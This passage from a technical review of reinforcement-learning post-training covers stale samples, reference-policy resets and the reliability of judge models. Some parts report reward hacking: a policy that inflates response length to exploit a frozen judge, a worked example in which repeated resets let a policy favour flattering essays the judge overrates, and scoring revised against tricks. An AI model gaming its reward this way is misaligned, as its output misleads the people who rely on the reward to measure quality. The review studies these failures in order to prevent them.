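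Online DPO tolerated old samples best, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Larger policies also tolerated old samples better, but larger reward models did not help. In a truly asynchronous version, where the samples were one update old, online DPO matched synchronous training at all three model sizes and trained 25% faster with the largest model, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

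Imitating the better of two samples did not hold up well as N grew, which seems to contradict its success on Tang and colleagues' shuffled record. The results probably differ because a loss that only imitates depends on how good the text is. Half of the shuffled responses came from a later and usually better policy, while all of Noukhovitch and colleagues' old samples came from an earlier and usually worse one.

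### Staleness in preference tasks

The first four rows below come from Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs with DPO, and the others come from Noukhovitch and colleagues. The chat scores are from AlpacaEval, where an earlier GPT-4 model is the judge, and ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests where GPT-4o is the judge.

| Task and method | New samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, 8B, DPO | Every update | 83.1 and 50.4 |
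| Chat, 8B, DPO | Every 5 updates | 78.7 and 49.8 |
| Chat, 8B, DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 and 43.0 |
| Chat, 8B, DPO | Never | 53.2 and 38.2 |
| Summaries, 410M, PPO | Every 1 or 2 updates | Similar win rates |
| Summaries, 410M, PPO | Every 4 to 64 updates | Lower win rates as the interval grows |
| Summaries, 410M, online DPO | Every 64 updates | Still learns, unlike PPO |
| Chat, 8B, online DPO | Asynchronously | Equal to synchronous training, about 40% faster |

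On AlpacaEval, renewing samples every 10 updates kept 95% of online training's advantage over offline training. On ArenaHard, it kept only about 40% with GPT-4o as the judge, but more than 90% with the earlier GPT-4 model. Because the result depends so much on the judge, the low figure is weak evidence that samples 10 updates old are too old for chat.

The number of updates is also a poor way to compare the age of data across studies. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs of 256 updates, the policy generated new samples only four times when N = 64. In a run of many thousands of updates with a low learning rate, a delay of 64 updates might hardly matter.

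### Staleness when answers can be checked

For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues' results show almost no loss of accuracy even at much longer intervals. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy on Math500 and on problems from NuminaMath, a larger collection.

| Task and method | New samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 8B, DPO | Every update | 58.7 and 39.6 |
| Mathematics, 8B, DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 and 39.4 |
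| Mathematics, 8B, DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 and 39.3 |
| Mathematics, 8B, DPO | Never | 53.7 and 36.4 |
| School mathematics, 1B | Asynchronously | Equal to synchronous training, about 70% faster |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO and two variants | Every 4, 8 or 16 updates | Lower average accuracy at 16 than at 4 |
| Mathematics and reasoning, VCPO | Up to 128 updates old | Stable training |

The school-mathematics result also comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues. The Qwen3 result comes from *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), where accuracy after 1,600 updates was lower with staler samples for all three algorithms. Old samples can therefore hurt some methods even when answers are checkable, and the difference between DPO and GRPO in this table may matter more than the difference between mathematics and chat.

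One reason may be that the methods store different information. A DPO pair records only that one response is better than another, which stays true as the policy improves. A group advantage records how much better a response was than the policy's average at the time. If an essay had a reward of 0.6 when the group's mean was 0.5, its stored advantage is positive. Training on it makes the essay more likely even if the mean has since risen to 0.7 and the essay is now below average. With right-or-wrong answers, the sign can't flip, because a correct answer never scores below the mean. The stored advantage can still be the wrong size. For example, it is too large if correct answers were rare when the policy wrote the response and are common now.

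### How old samples destabilise policy gradients

A policy gradient is also an average over the current policy's samples, so samples from an older copy need a correction. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's contribution by

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the copy that wrote the response. If the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the old copy gave it 0.2, the token counts 1.5 times. To prevent large steps, both algorithms usually clip this ratio to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A token whose ratio has already left the range in the direction of the update has no further effect.

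With very old samples, clipping removes much of what the policy could have learned. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning, so the old responses still contained useful information. But the wider range later let training collapse. The paper traces the collapse to tokens from below-average responses that the current policy already gives a much lower probability than the old copy of the policy did. Lowering their probability further teaches the policy little and can destabilise it.

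Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, describe a second problem, which affects whole responses. When the policy has moved far, a few responses get very large weights and the rest almost none. The effective sample size measures the damage:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If seven of eight responses have a weight of 0.1 and the last has a weight of 8, the effective size is about 1.2, so the update is nearly as noisy as one based on a single response. Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective size falls and uses a baseline designed to reduce the noise in weighted samples. VCPO kept training stable with samples 128 updates old. Part of that stability comes from learning less from unreliable batches, so it doesn't prove that old samples are as useful as new ones.

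Staleness can also reduce the variety of a policy's outputs. *BAPO* (2025) found that with GRPO, older samples narrowed the policy's token choices faster, while the algorithm clipped more tokens and training became less stable. A narrower policy explores less, so even its fresh samples may contain fewer useful differences.

Most individual tokens stay usable for a long time. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* tested whether each stored token still counted as on-policy and accepted 80% to 95% of them throughout training, even with 16 updates per batch. Whole responses become outdated much faster. If each token in a 500-token essay independently had a 95% chance of passing, fewer than one essay in a billion would pass. This helps explain why corrections for single tokens remain manageable when weights for entire responses do not.

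Other researchers change the objective so that it no longer assumes fresh samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method of this kind equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and needed fewer samples because it could reuse old ones. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses another objective designed for old data, and is among the few papers to apply one to preference tuning as well as mathematics. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) instead overlaps generating samples and training within each round while keeping all samples strictly on-policy, and reports much higher speed with comparable results. If that holds for larger systems, developers may not need to accept old samples to keep their processors busy.

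## Does moving the reference policy restart stalled training?

Fresh samples don't change the reference policy, the frozen copy from which the KL penalty measures the trained policy's divergence. A large penalty weight β keeps the policy near the starting model and limits how much it can improve, while a small β allows more improvement but also lets the policy drift, and it may lose good responses. A reference reset replaces the frozen copy with the latest policy, so the measured divergence drops to zero and the policy can move again.

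*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) describes a performance ceiling that arises because the usual penalty keeps a model from exploring reasoning that the reference policy would almost never produce. Resetting the reference policy raises that ceiling gradually, but it can't help with a response to which the starting model gives zero probability.

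### Many small steps instead of one

Suppose the starting model writes a good essay 10% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time, and the judge gives them rewards of 1 and 0. The exact solution of the penalised problem multiplies the odds of a good essay by e^(1/β). For β = 1, this factor is about 2.7, so the share of good essays rises from 10% to 23% and stays there however long training continues.

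If the 23% policy becomes the new reference, the next exact step multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, and the share reaches 45%. Three more resets raise it to 69%, 86% and 94%. No single step at β = 1 from the original model could raise the share that high.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that T exact rounds with penalty β end at the same policy as one exact round with the weaker penalty β/T. Five rounds at β = 1 therefore match one round at β = 0.2. If training always found the exact solution, resets would only relax the constraint, and lowering β would give the same result. Any further benefit has to come from how training approaches the solution, since real training takes gradient steps and can get stuck before it arrives.

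### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study that path. They define a policy's coverage of the best responses as

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(Y*|x)

where Y* is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt x. For one prompt, this is the number of samples the policy needs on average to produce a best response. If it writes one half the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on another, C is the average of 2 and 20, which is 11. A smaller C means better coverage.

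Huang and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient can fail even when the starting model has a small C, meaning that sampling a few responses and keeping the best already works well. For any small target error ε, they construct a case where C starts at 6 but the policy must first pass through a point where C is exponentially large in 1/√ε. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward, and stay there, is exponentially large too. This holds with no penalty or any fixed penalty. Sampling noise can't be the cause because the gradients are exact, and interference between responses can't be the cause because each response has its own adjustable score.

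The construction has one prompt and three kinds of response. For ε = 0.01, in terms of essays:

| Essay | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 16.7% |
| Near-best | 0.97 | 33.3% |
| 100 bad essays | 0 | 0.5% each |

Policy gradient changes each essay's score at a rate equal to the essay's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward, which starts at 0.49. The best essay's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.167 × 0.51 = 0.085, and the near-best essay's at 0.333 × 0.48 = 0.16. The near-best essay gains faster because the policy writes it more often, and its advantage in speed grows as it becomes more common.

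The bad essays lose probability mainly because the near-best essay's score rises relative to theirs. It also rises relative to the best essay's score, so the best essay eventually becomes rare too. The average reward rises throughout because a near-best essay is far better than a bad one. By the time the bad essays are gone, the policy almost never writes the best essay. The gradient that would favour the best essay is proportional to its probability, so progress nearly stops.

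A fixed penalty doesn't prevent this. β can be at most about 2.2ε if the final policy is to come within ε of the best reward. A penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the best essay has become extremely rare.

The full version of the theorem gives explicit constants. With the largest learning rate it covers, 0.2, they guarantee at least this many steps:

| Target error ε | Reward gap between best and near-best | Minimum steps, fixed penalty | Minimum steps, no penalty |
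|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 681 | about 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | about 6 × 10^10 | about 10^270 |

The theorem rules out almost nothing at an error of 1%. It implies very long delays at the smaller error targets, but by then the policy already earns at least 99.7% of the possible reward, so for most purposes its training is finished.

A saturated comparison could make such tiny gaps matter. If an essay is six Bradley-Terry points ahead of a reference response that has become too weak, it gets a reward of 0.9975. An essay eight points ahead gets 0.9997. The second essay is much better, but its reward is only about 0.002 higher. An outdated reference response may therefore create the kind of near-tie in which policy gradient loses the best response.

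Huang and colleagues also simulated a version with a larger gap, where the second-best response earns 0.8 and the starting model writes the best one about 6% of the time. With a fixed reference and a weak penalty, the policy took 7,364 steps to first reach a reward of 0.99. With a penalty about 30 times stronger, it took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10. The weak penalty was already loose enough for the policy to reach the target, so the faster progress must have come from a better path to it.

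### Why a strong penalty and frequent resets work together

An exact penalised step multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. That factor depends only on the reward, so a common response has no advantage over a rare one. In the essay example with β = 1, the best essay gains about 3% on the near-best one in every round. It starts out half as likely and is ten times as likely after 100 rounds. Its probability never falls, and after t exact rounds the policy's shortfall from the best reward is at most

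β × ln(C) / t

where C is the starting model's coverage. For C = 6 and β = 1, 180 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.01.

Training can only approximate the exact solution to each round, and a strong penalty makes this easier. The penalty keeps the policy close to both the reference and that solution, so no response that matters becomes rare enough for its gradient to vanish. Resetting the reference between rounds then lets these small changes add up to a large one. Huang and colleagues call the general scheme approximate policy mirror descent. If every round ends close enough to its exact solution, then on most prompts the policy keeps producing best responses at least half as often as the starting model did.

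For C = 6, β = 1 and a target error of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of its exact solution. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round, which is very unlikely to get that close.

The complete guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO. In these versions, the policy adjusts weights on fixed features, the reward is a linear function of the same features, and a whole response counts as one choice instead of a sequence of tokens. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε³, which is eventually slower than exponential growth as ε shrinks. But at ε = 0.0001, that formula gives roughly 10^13 steps for the essay example even without its constants, which is more than the proven minimum for a fixed penalty. At practical levels of accuracy, the simulation is therefore better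 evidence for resets than the comparison of bounds.

In the theory, sampling fresh pairs and updating the reference policy are separate choices. Online DPO samples fresh pairs from the current policy but usually keeps the starting model as its reference policy. Huang and colleagues argue that this method is prone to the same loss of coverage, because it has the same solution as training with the fixed penalty. Kimi K1.5 and K2 were instead trained with the current policy as the reference. Training with no penalty avoids the ceiling, but the policy can then lose its best responses.

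### Resets in long runs

ProRL is a method for unusually long reinforcement learning runs on tasks with checkable answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training of this kind stalls after a few hundred steps because divergence from a fixed reference policy accumulates until it dominates the objective. ProRL therefore resets the reference policy periodically.

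The survey's formula for the update shows how the penalty can take over. In ProRL, as in GRPO, the update pushes each sampled token up or down in proportion to

(weighted advantage) + β × (π_ref / π − 1)

where π_ref and π are the probabilities that the two models give the token. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The second term is then −0.5β, which pushes the token back down. While the advantages are large, this hardly matters. In a silent group, where every response gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and the pull towards the old model is all that remains.

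A reset sets π_ref equal to π, which removes the pull toward the old reference policy but doesn't change the advantages. If training has stalled because the policy beats an old reference response every time, a reset lets the policy stop sliding back but gives it no new information about which responses are better.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports two kinds of problem that led to a reset. In one case, continuing a run caused a sharp drop in scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. In other cases, progress levelled off while divergence from the reference policy suddenly rose. The reset replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's state at the same time, after which training could continue.

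ProRL clears the optimiser's state as well as changing the reference policy. That state consists of running averages of past gradients, which determine the direction and size of each step. If those averages caused the instability, clearing them alone might have been enough. A fair test would start three copies from the same stalled checkpoint and give one a new reference policy, one a cleared optimiser and one both.

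### The same resets with three algorithms

Zhang and Zhang tested resets more directly. Their method, GGPO, gives each response an adjusted reward:

R = r − β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

At the exact solution of the penalised problem, all responses to a prompt have the same adjusted reward. GGPO's loss measures how unequal these rewards are within a group, and training reduces it. An earlier method, AGRO, uses their variance instead. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates with β = 0.01 and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks:

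| Algorithm | Fixed reference | Reset every 320 updates | Reset every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| AGRO | 41.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| GGPO | 33.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

The first figure for GRPO and the last figures for AGRO and GGPO are averages of three training runs, and the other figures come from single runs. The standard deviation across each set of three runs was below 0.2 points. GRPO did not improve, but the gains for AGRO and GGPO are much too large to be noise.

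As in Huang and colleagues' simulation, GGPO was held back by the difficulty of reaching the optimal policy for its original reference, not by the limits of that policy. At β = 0.01, one exact step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^100, or about 10^43, so the optimal policy already answers correctly almost every time wherever the reference has any real chance of doing so.

The size of the reference term probably explains why the algorithms differ. In GGPO and AGRO, the log ratio covers the whole response. If training has made each of 1,000 tokens 10% more likely, the log ratio is about 95, and with β = 0.01 a correct answer's adjusted reward falls from 1 to 0.05. That is barely above the reward for a wrong answer whose probability hasn't changed. Resetting the reference policy restores the difference. In GRPO, when a token has become more likely, the reference term pushes it back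 down with a strength of at most 0.01 at the same β. Advantages are around 1, so a reset had almost nothing to remove.

Replacing the reference policy therefore helps with some plateaus but not all. It helps when the reference strongly influences the update, either because the penalty is strong or because the algorithm compares whole responses with it.

### When the reference policy is part of the reward

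*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to favour moving references. Its reward model scores each token by the log ratio between its own probability for the token and a reference policy's. The researchers compared two references, the initial fine-tuned model and the behaviour policy (the copy of the policy that generated the current batch). On five mathematics benchmarks, the behaviour policy raised the average accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.2% to 16.7%, and of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.8% to 4.8%.

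With the behaviour policy as the reference, the Qwen model improved on all five benchmarks and the Llama model on three. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance. When the initial model is the reference, estimates made from the current policy's samples need a correction factor for the difference between the two models, and that factor becomes erratic as the models diverge. The factor is always 1 when the behaviour policy is the reference.

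In this experiment, however, the reference sets the zero point of the reward and doesn't limit how far the policy may move. The result therefore supports keeping a reward model's scale current, but it provides little evidence about resetting a KL penalty.

DPO also includes the reference policy in its implied reward, and resetting the reference policy has a stronger effect there. The reset returns every pair's margin to 0, so the weight of a pair learned with a margin of 4 rises from 0.018 back to 0.5. In the earlier example with 5% wrong labels, mislabelled pairs' share of the total weight drops from about 74% to 5%.

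But resetting the reference policy doesn't change the old preference pairs. Suppose judges prefer essay A to essay B 80% of the time. DPO stops when the margin reaches about 1.4, which reproduces this figure. After a reset it adds another 1.4, and after five rounds the policy behaves as if judges preferred A 99.9% of the time. Training has restarted, but it only exaggerates the old preference. A soft update, which moves the reference policy a little towards the trained one at every step, has the same effect more gradually.

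### How far the policy drifts from the original model

The main objection to resets is that after each one, the penalty no longer measures drift from the original model. In the two-essay example, the KL divergences of the five steps range from 0.04 to 0.12 and add up to 0.42, but the final policy's divergence from the original model is 1.96. A developer who looks only at the penalty would see less than a quarter of the drift.

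With exact steps and right-or-wrong rewards, the policy's drift from the original model is still limited. The relative probabilities of the correct answers never change, so the policy approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed. If the original model answers correctly with probability p, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/p), which is 2.3 for p = 0.1 and 6.9 for p = 0.001.

Approximate steps offer no such protection, because each round's errors become part of the next reference policy and nothing pulls the policy back. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee for imperfect rounds multiplies the fitting errors by a factor that grows with the square of the number of rounds. It also requires β to be more than about twice the maximum response length in tokens, or over 2,000 if the maximum is 1,000. Their experiments used a β of 0.01, so the guarantee doesn't cover the runs that worked.

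In those runs, Zhang and Zhang also measured the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers was correct. It was 62.7% for the original model, 69.4% for the better of the two other algorithms and 73.9% for GGPO with resets. The policy therefore did not become more reliable by giving up problems it could previously solve only occasionally. But all five benchmarks test mathematics, the subject of the training, so they can't show whether the model got worse at anything else.

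Imperfect judges make drift more dangerous. Suppose the original model writes sound essays 1,000 times as often as flattering ones, and the judge scores flattering essays 0.1 points too high. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the exact solution still produces 905 sound essays for every flattering one. After 100 rounds, each solved exactly and followed by a reset, the policy produces 22 flattering essays for every sound one. The judge's error stays the same size, but each reset lets the policy exploit it again. The reset experiments described above used mathematics and programming tasks with answers a program can check, so they barely test for this problem.

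A reset also gives up the penalty's protection against text that the reward model can't score accurately, unless researchers update the reward model too. *DeepSeekMath* updated it at each reset. Without that update, a reset moves the policy into text that the reward model wasn't trained on.

Developers can limit the drift without giving up resets. They can keep the original model in memory and go on measuring the divergence from it, since the usual reading returns to zero at every reset. They can also apply two penalties, one towards the latest reference with strength β₁ and a weaker one towards the original model with strength β₂. Setting the policy equal to the latest reference in the exact solution shows where such training ends:

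final policy ∝ π_original(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β₂)

β₁ has dropped out. It controls the size of each step, while β₂ alone decides how far the policy can finally move. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.2, the two-essay policy takes small steps and stops at 94% good essays, however many resets follow.

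## Can the judge still rank the responses as they improve?

Reference resets, fresh samples and stronger reference responses all let the policy move further from the texts its judge was trained on, but none of them helps if the judge ranks the new responses wrongly.

Tang and colleagues tested the judge, which was trained only on the stored pairs, during one of their online runs. At each stage of training, they measured how often it agreed with the larger golden model on pairs sampled from the policy. Agreement fell as the policy moved away from the stored texts, which they think partly explains why the policy eventually got worse. The judge still ranked these pairs more accurately than the trained policies did.

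The texts had become less familiar to the judge, which may explain the fall. The two responses in each pair may also have become closer in quality, and so harder for any judge to rank. The golden model was trained on the same older texts, so its rankings may have become less reliable too.

### Judges trained on weaker models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, so they could check the judge's verdicts without a golden model. Nine language models answered olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, with 20 attempts at each problem. The weaker models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts and the stronger ones in 42% to 50%. Each pair shown to the judge had one right and one wrong solution by the same model, and the weak and strong pairs covered the same problems.

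Three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters learned to pick the right solution from 70,000 weak or strong training examples. Their training used explanations written by GPT-4o, and consisted of imitation, DPO or both. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right solution in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. These are the accuracies, in percent, on new problems for judges trained with both methods:

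| Judge | Training pairs | Weak models' solutions | Strong models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | Weak | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| | Strong | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| | Weak | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| | Strong | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| | Weak | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| | Strong | 68.5 | 71.1 |

After training on weak pairs, all three judges were less accurate on strong solutions than on weak ones, whichever of the three training methods was used. The gap ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points and averaged 3.6. But the untrained judges were also less accurate on strong solutions, by 3.5 points on average, so much of the gap seems to come from strong solutions being harder to judge, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible.

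The age of the training data also matters. On the same strong solutions, judges trained on strong pairs were more accurate than judges trained on weak pairs in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In eight of the nine, the judges trained on strong pairs were more accurate on strong solutions than on weak ones, while untrained judges showed the opposite pattern. Renewing the data had little effect on accuracy on older responses, where the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

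On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the drops were at most 1.8 points, and the gains from new data were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Briefly updating an old judge didn't work as well as training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on weak pairs and trained them for one more pass on strong pairs. On new problems, the judges trained from scratch were still 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears for two of the three models.

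New prompts can also be harder for a judge than new responses to familiar prompts. The Mistral judge trained with DPO on strong pairs was right 79.1% of the time on new solutions to familiar problems, but only 69.7% of the time on unfamiliar problems. A developer who updates the responses but keeps the judge's old prompts may therefore leave the judge much weaker on unfamiliar problems.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

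Singh and colleagues did not train a policy with these judges, but Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text.

They first trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. It was right for 79% of new pairs. Gold then labelled more pairs of human-written stories to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to answer immediately by imitating Gold's labels, and others learned through GRPO to reason before answering. Each judge was used to train a policy through online DPO, for about 460 steps in the main runs, and Gold rated the policies by comparing their stories.

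At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judge that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Its average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. In five settings, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. The reasoning judges' policies also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

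The same mismatch appeared between versions of a single judge. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters improved from 59.7% to 82.3% accuracy over 300 training steps, but its version from step 250, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final version did.

When judges answered immediately, increasing the judge's size helped even if it was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 for a judge of the same size, 1,549 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1,719 for one with 14 billion. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

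A judge's accuracy on old pairs is an incomplete guide partly because it counts errors without showing which responses the judge gets wrong. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that random errors mostly slow learning. A judge with fewer errors can do more damage if those errors all favour a habit that the policy can easily adopt. Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning that worked on human stories may have become unreliable on the policy's stories, but they did not measure the judges' accuracy on those stories.

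Their ranking also depends on Gold, which answers immediately and may share preferences with the smaller judges that do the same. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the story from the policy trained with the immediate judge in 42 of them, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in ranking. The experiment is a good reason to test a judge by training a policy with it, but it is weak evidence for avoiding judges that reason.

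### When the two responses are nearly alike

In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak opened with the same line. Two new samples from such a policy may give the judge very little to compare.

A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better of two essays 90% of the time if their scores differ by 2.2 points, but only 56% of the time if the difference shrinks to a ninth of that. The earlier example assumed that a judge errs in 5% of comparisons however close the essays are, but at the smaller difference this judge gets 44% of the labels wrong. Restoring 90% accuracy would take a majority vote of about 110 independent verdicts, but repeated verdicts from one judge are rarely independent.

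*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied self-rewarding training, where a model scores its own responses and then learns through DPO from the best and worst of seven. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the two responses shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike.

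Choosing the best and worst of seven samples should have helped by giving pairs that differ more in quality, but this evidently didn't offset the loss of variety. If quality follows a normal distribution and the scores are accurate, the best and worst of seven are on average 2.4 times as far apart as two random samples.

Besides making labels less reliable, similar responses weaken the DPO update. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the two directions in its gradient:

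‖∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)‖ ≤ C × ‖h_w − h_l‖

h_w and h_l are the model's representations of the preferred and rejected responses, and C is a constant for the pair. Raising the probability of one response while lowering that of a near copy changes almost nothing. Unlike a stored pair that the model has already learned, a fresh pair of similar responses can have its full starting weight and still produce hardly any update. The proof is idealised, since it treats each text as a point in a continuous space.

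### Bringing back an older model's responses

Wang and colleagues restore the contrast by using the initial model for the rejected side. For each prompt, one round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best response is the preferred one. The worst of all 14 is the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
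4. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred response, it takes its place. The rejected response stays the same.
5. The current model trains on the improved pairs and becomes the model for the next round.

A round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The AlpacaEval results are win rates in percent:

| Pairs for Llama-3.1-8B | Rounds | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
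|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Both sides from the current model | 4 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| Initial model added on the rejected side | 4 | 29.1 | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| Future model also added on the preferred side | 2 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 14.6 |

Using old responses as the rejected ones accounts for 72% to 96% of the gain, depending on the column. The full method also improved results when an outside judge supplied the scores, so the gain doesn't depend on the model judging itself. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 18.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for Llama-3.1-70B.

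These results seem to conflict with the evidence that a policy learns most from faults it still has, but the short runs may explain this. After two to four rounds, the policy probably still shares many of the initial model's faults, and the method can reject one of the current model's own responses if it is the worst. Each round also uses the current model as its reference policy, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In a much longer run, the policy would learn less and less from the initial model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure how many labels were wrong, so they can't separate the benefit of more reliable labels from that of stronger updates.

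Developers therefore face a trade-off. When two responses differ widely in quality, the judge can easily rank them, but the policy soon learns the difference. Smaller differences can reveal what the policy still has to improve, but the judge often ranks those pairs wrongly. BRPO is prone to these errors because it compares a policy's samples with one another. In Geng and colleagues' tests, larger differences stopped helping beyond a certain point, so the most useful pairs may be those with a moderate difference in quality.

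Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give an example of how much harder the narrow comparison is. They fitted a small judge to tell GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses. It scored the demonstration higher in 83% of pairs for responses meant for adults and 91% for those meant for children. They then used the judge to pick the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B. Another model preferred the judge's choice to a random alternative in only 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 16 responses were often similar, so even a perfect judge might not have done much better than a random choice.

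### Refitting the judge during training

Older responses can widen a comparison, but they don't train the judge to assess new ones. Meta trained its judge on newer responses through repeated rounds of data collection for Llama 2, but each round required new human labels.

PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, avoids the labels by treating the demonstrations as better than the policy's responses. Its judge uses only eight features of a response: helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another model, length, and mixture of topics. From these features it estimates the probability D that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is log D. During training, PARED refits the judge's feature weights to the initial data and the policy's recent responses.

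They compared this renewed judge with one that stayed frozen after its first fitting. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 4,000 demonstrations. The results are win rates against the original model, in percent, leaving out ties:

| Features | Starting policy | Frozen judge | Renewed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without length | Original model | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Without length | Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 83.7 | 84.6 |
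| With length | Original model | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| With length | Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 58.1 | 85.8 |

The fine-tuned policy had a win rate of 79.0% before reinforcement learning, so training it against the frozen judge with the length feature made it much worse. That judge had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. The policy exploited this, and its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the frozen judge scored the policy's response above the demonstration in about 92% of pairs. With the renewed judge, responses stayed near 648 tokens.

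Without the length feature, refitting the judge added about one point, which is within the error margins. In this experiment, a developer who noticed that the policy was exploiting length and removed that feature would have gained almost as much as one who kept refitting the judge. Refitting matters more when nobody knows in advance which feature the policy will exploit.

PARED also has a limit similar to SPIN's. As the policy's features approach those of the demonstrations, the judge can no longer distinguish them and the reward weakens. New human preferences avoid this limit because people can still prefer one of two responses when both are better than the demonstrations.

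### Revising what the judge looks for

A developer can also keep the judging model and change how it scores responses. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent reviews the scoring system every five steps of reinforcement learning. The agent reads recent responses and their scores and looks for three problems: high scores for tricks, faults that the criteria miss, and scores too close together to guide learning. It then tests several changes on the same responses. The scoring system changes only if one fixes the problem without spoiling scores that were already useful.

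The changes can affect the criteria, how the judge applies them, or how several scores combine into one reward. For example, a new criterion about invented statistics may barely lower a response's average score, while a separate penalty for inventing statistics can lower it a lot.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on writing and role-play tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B served as the judging model throughout. Three other models scored the results:

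| Scoring system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed set of criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final system from the EvoRS run, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, whole system can change | 57.0 | 65.7 |

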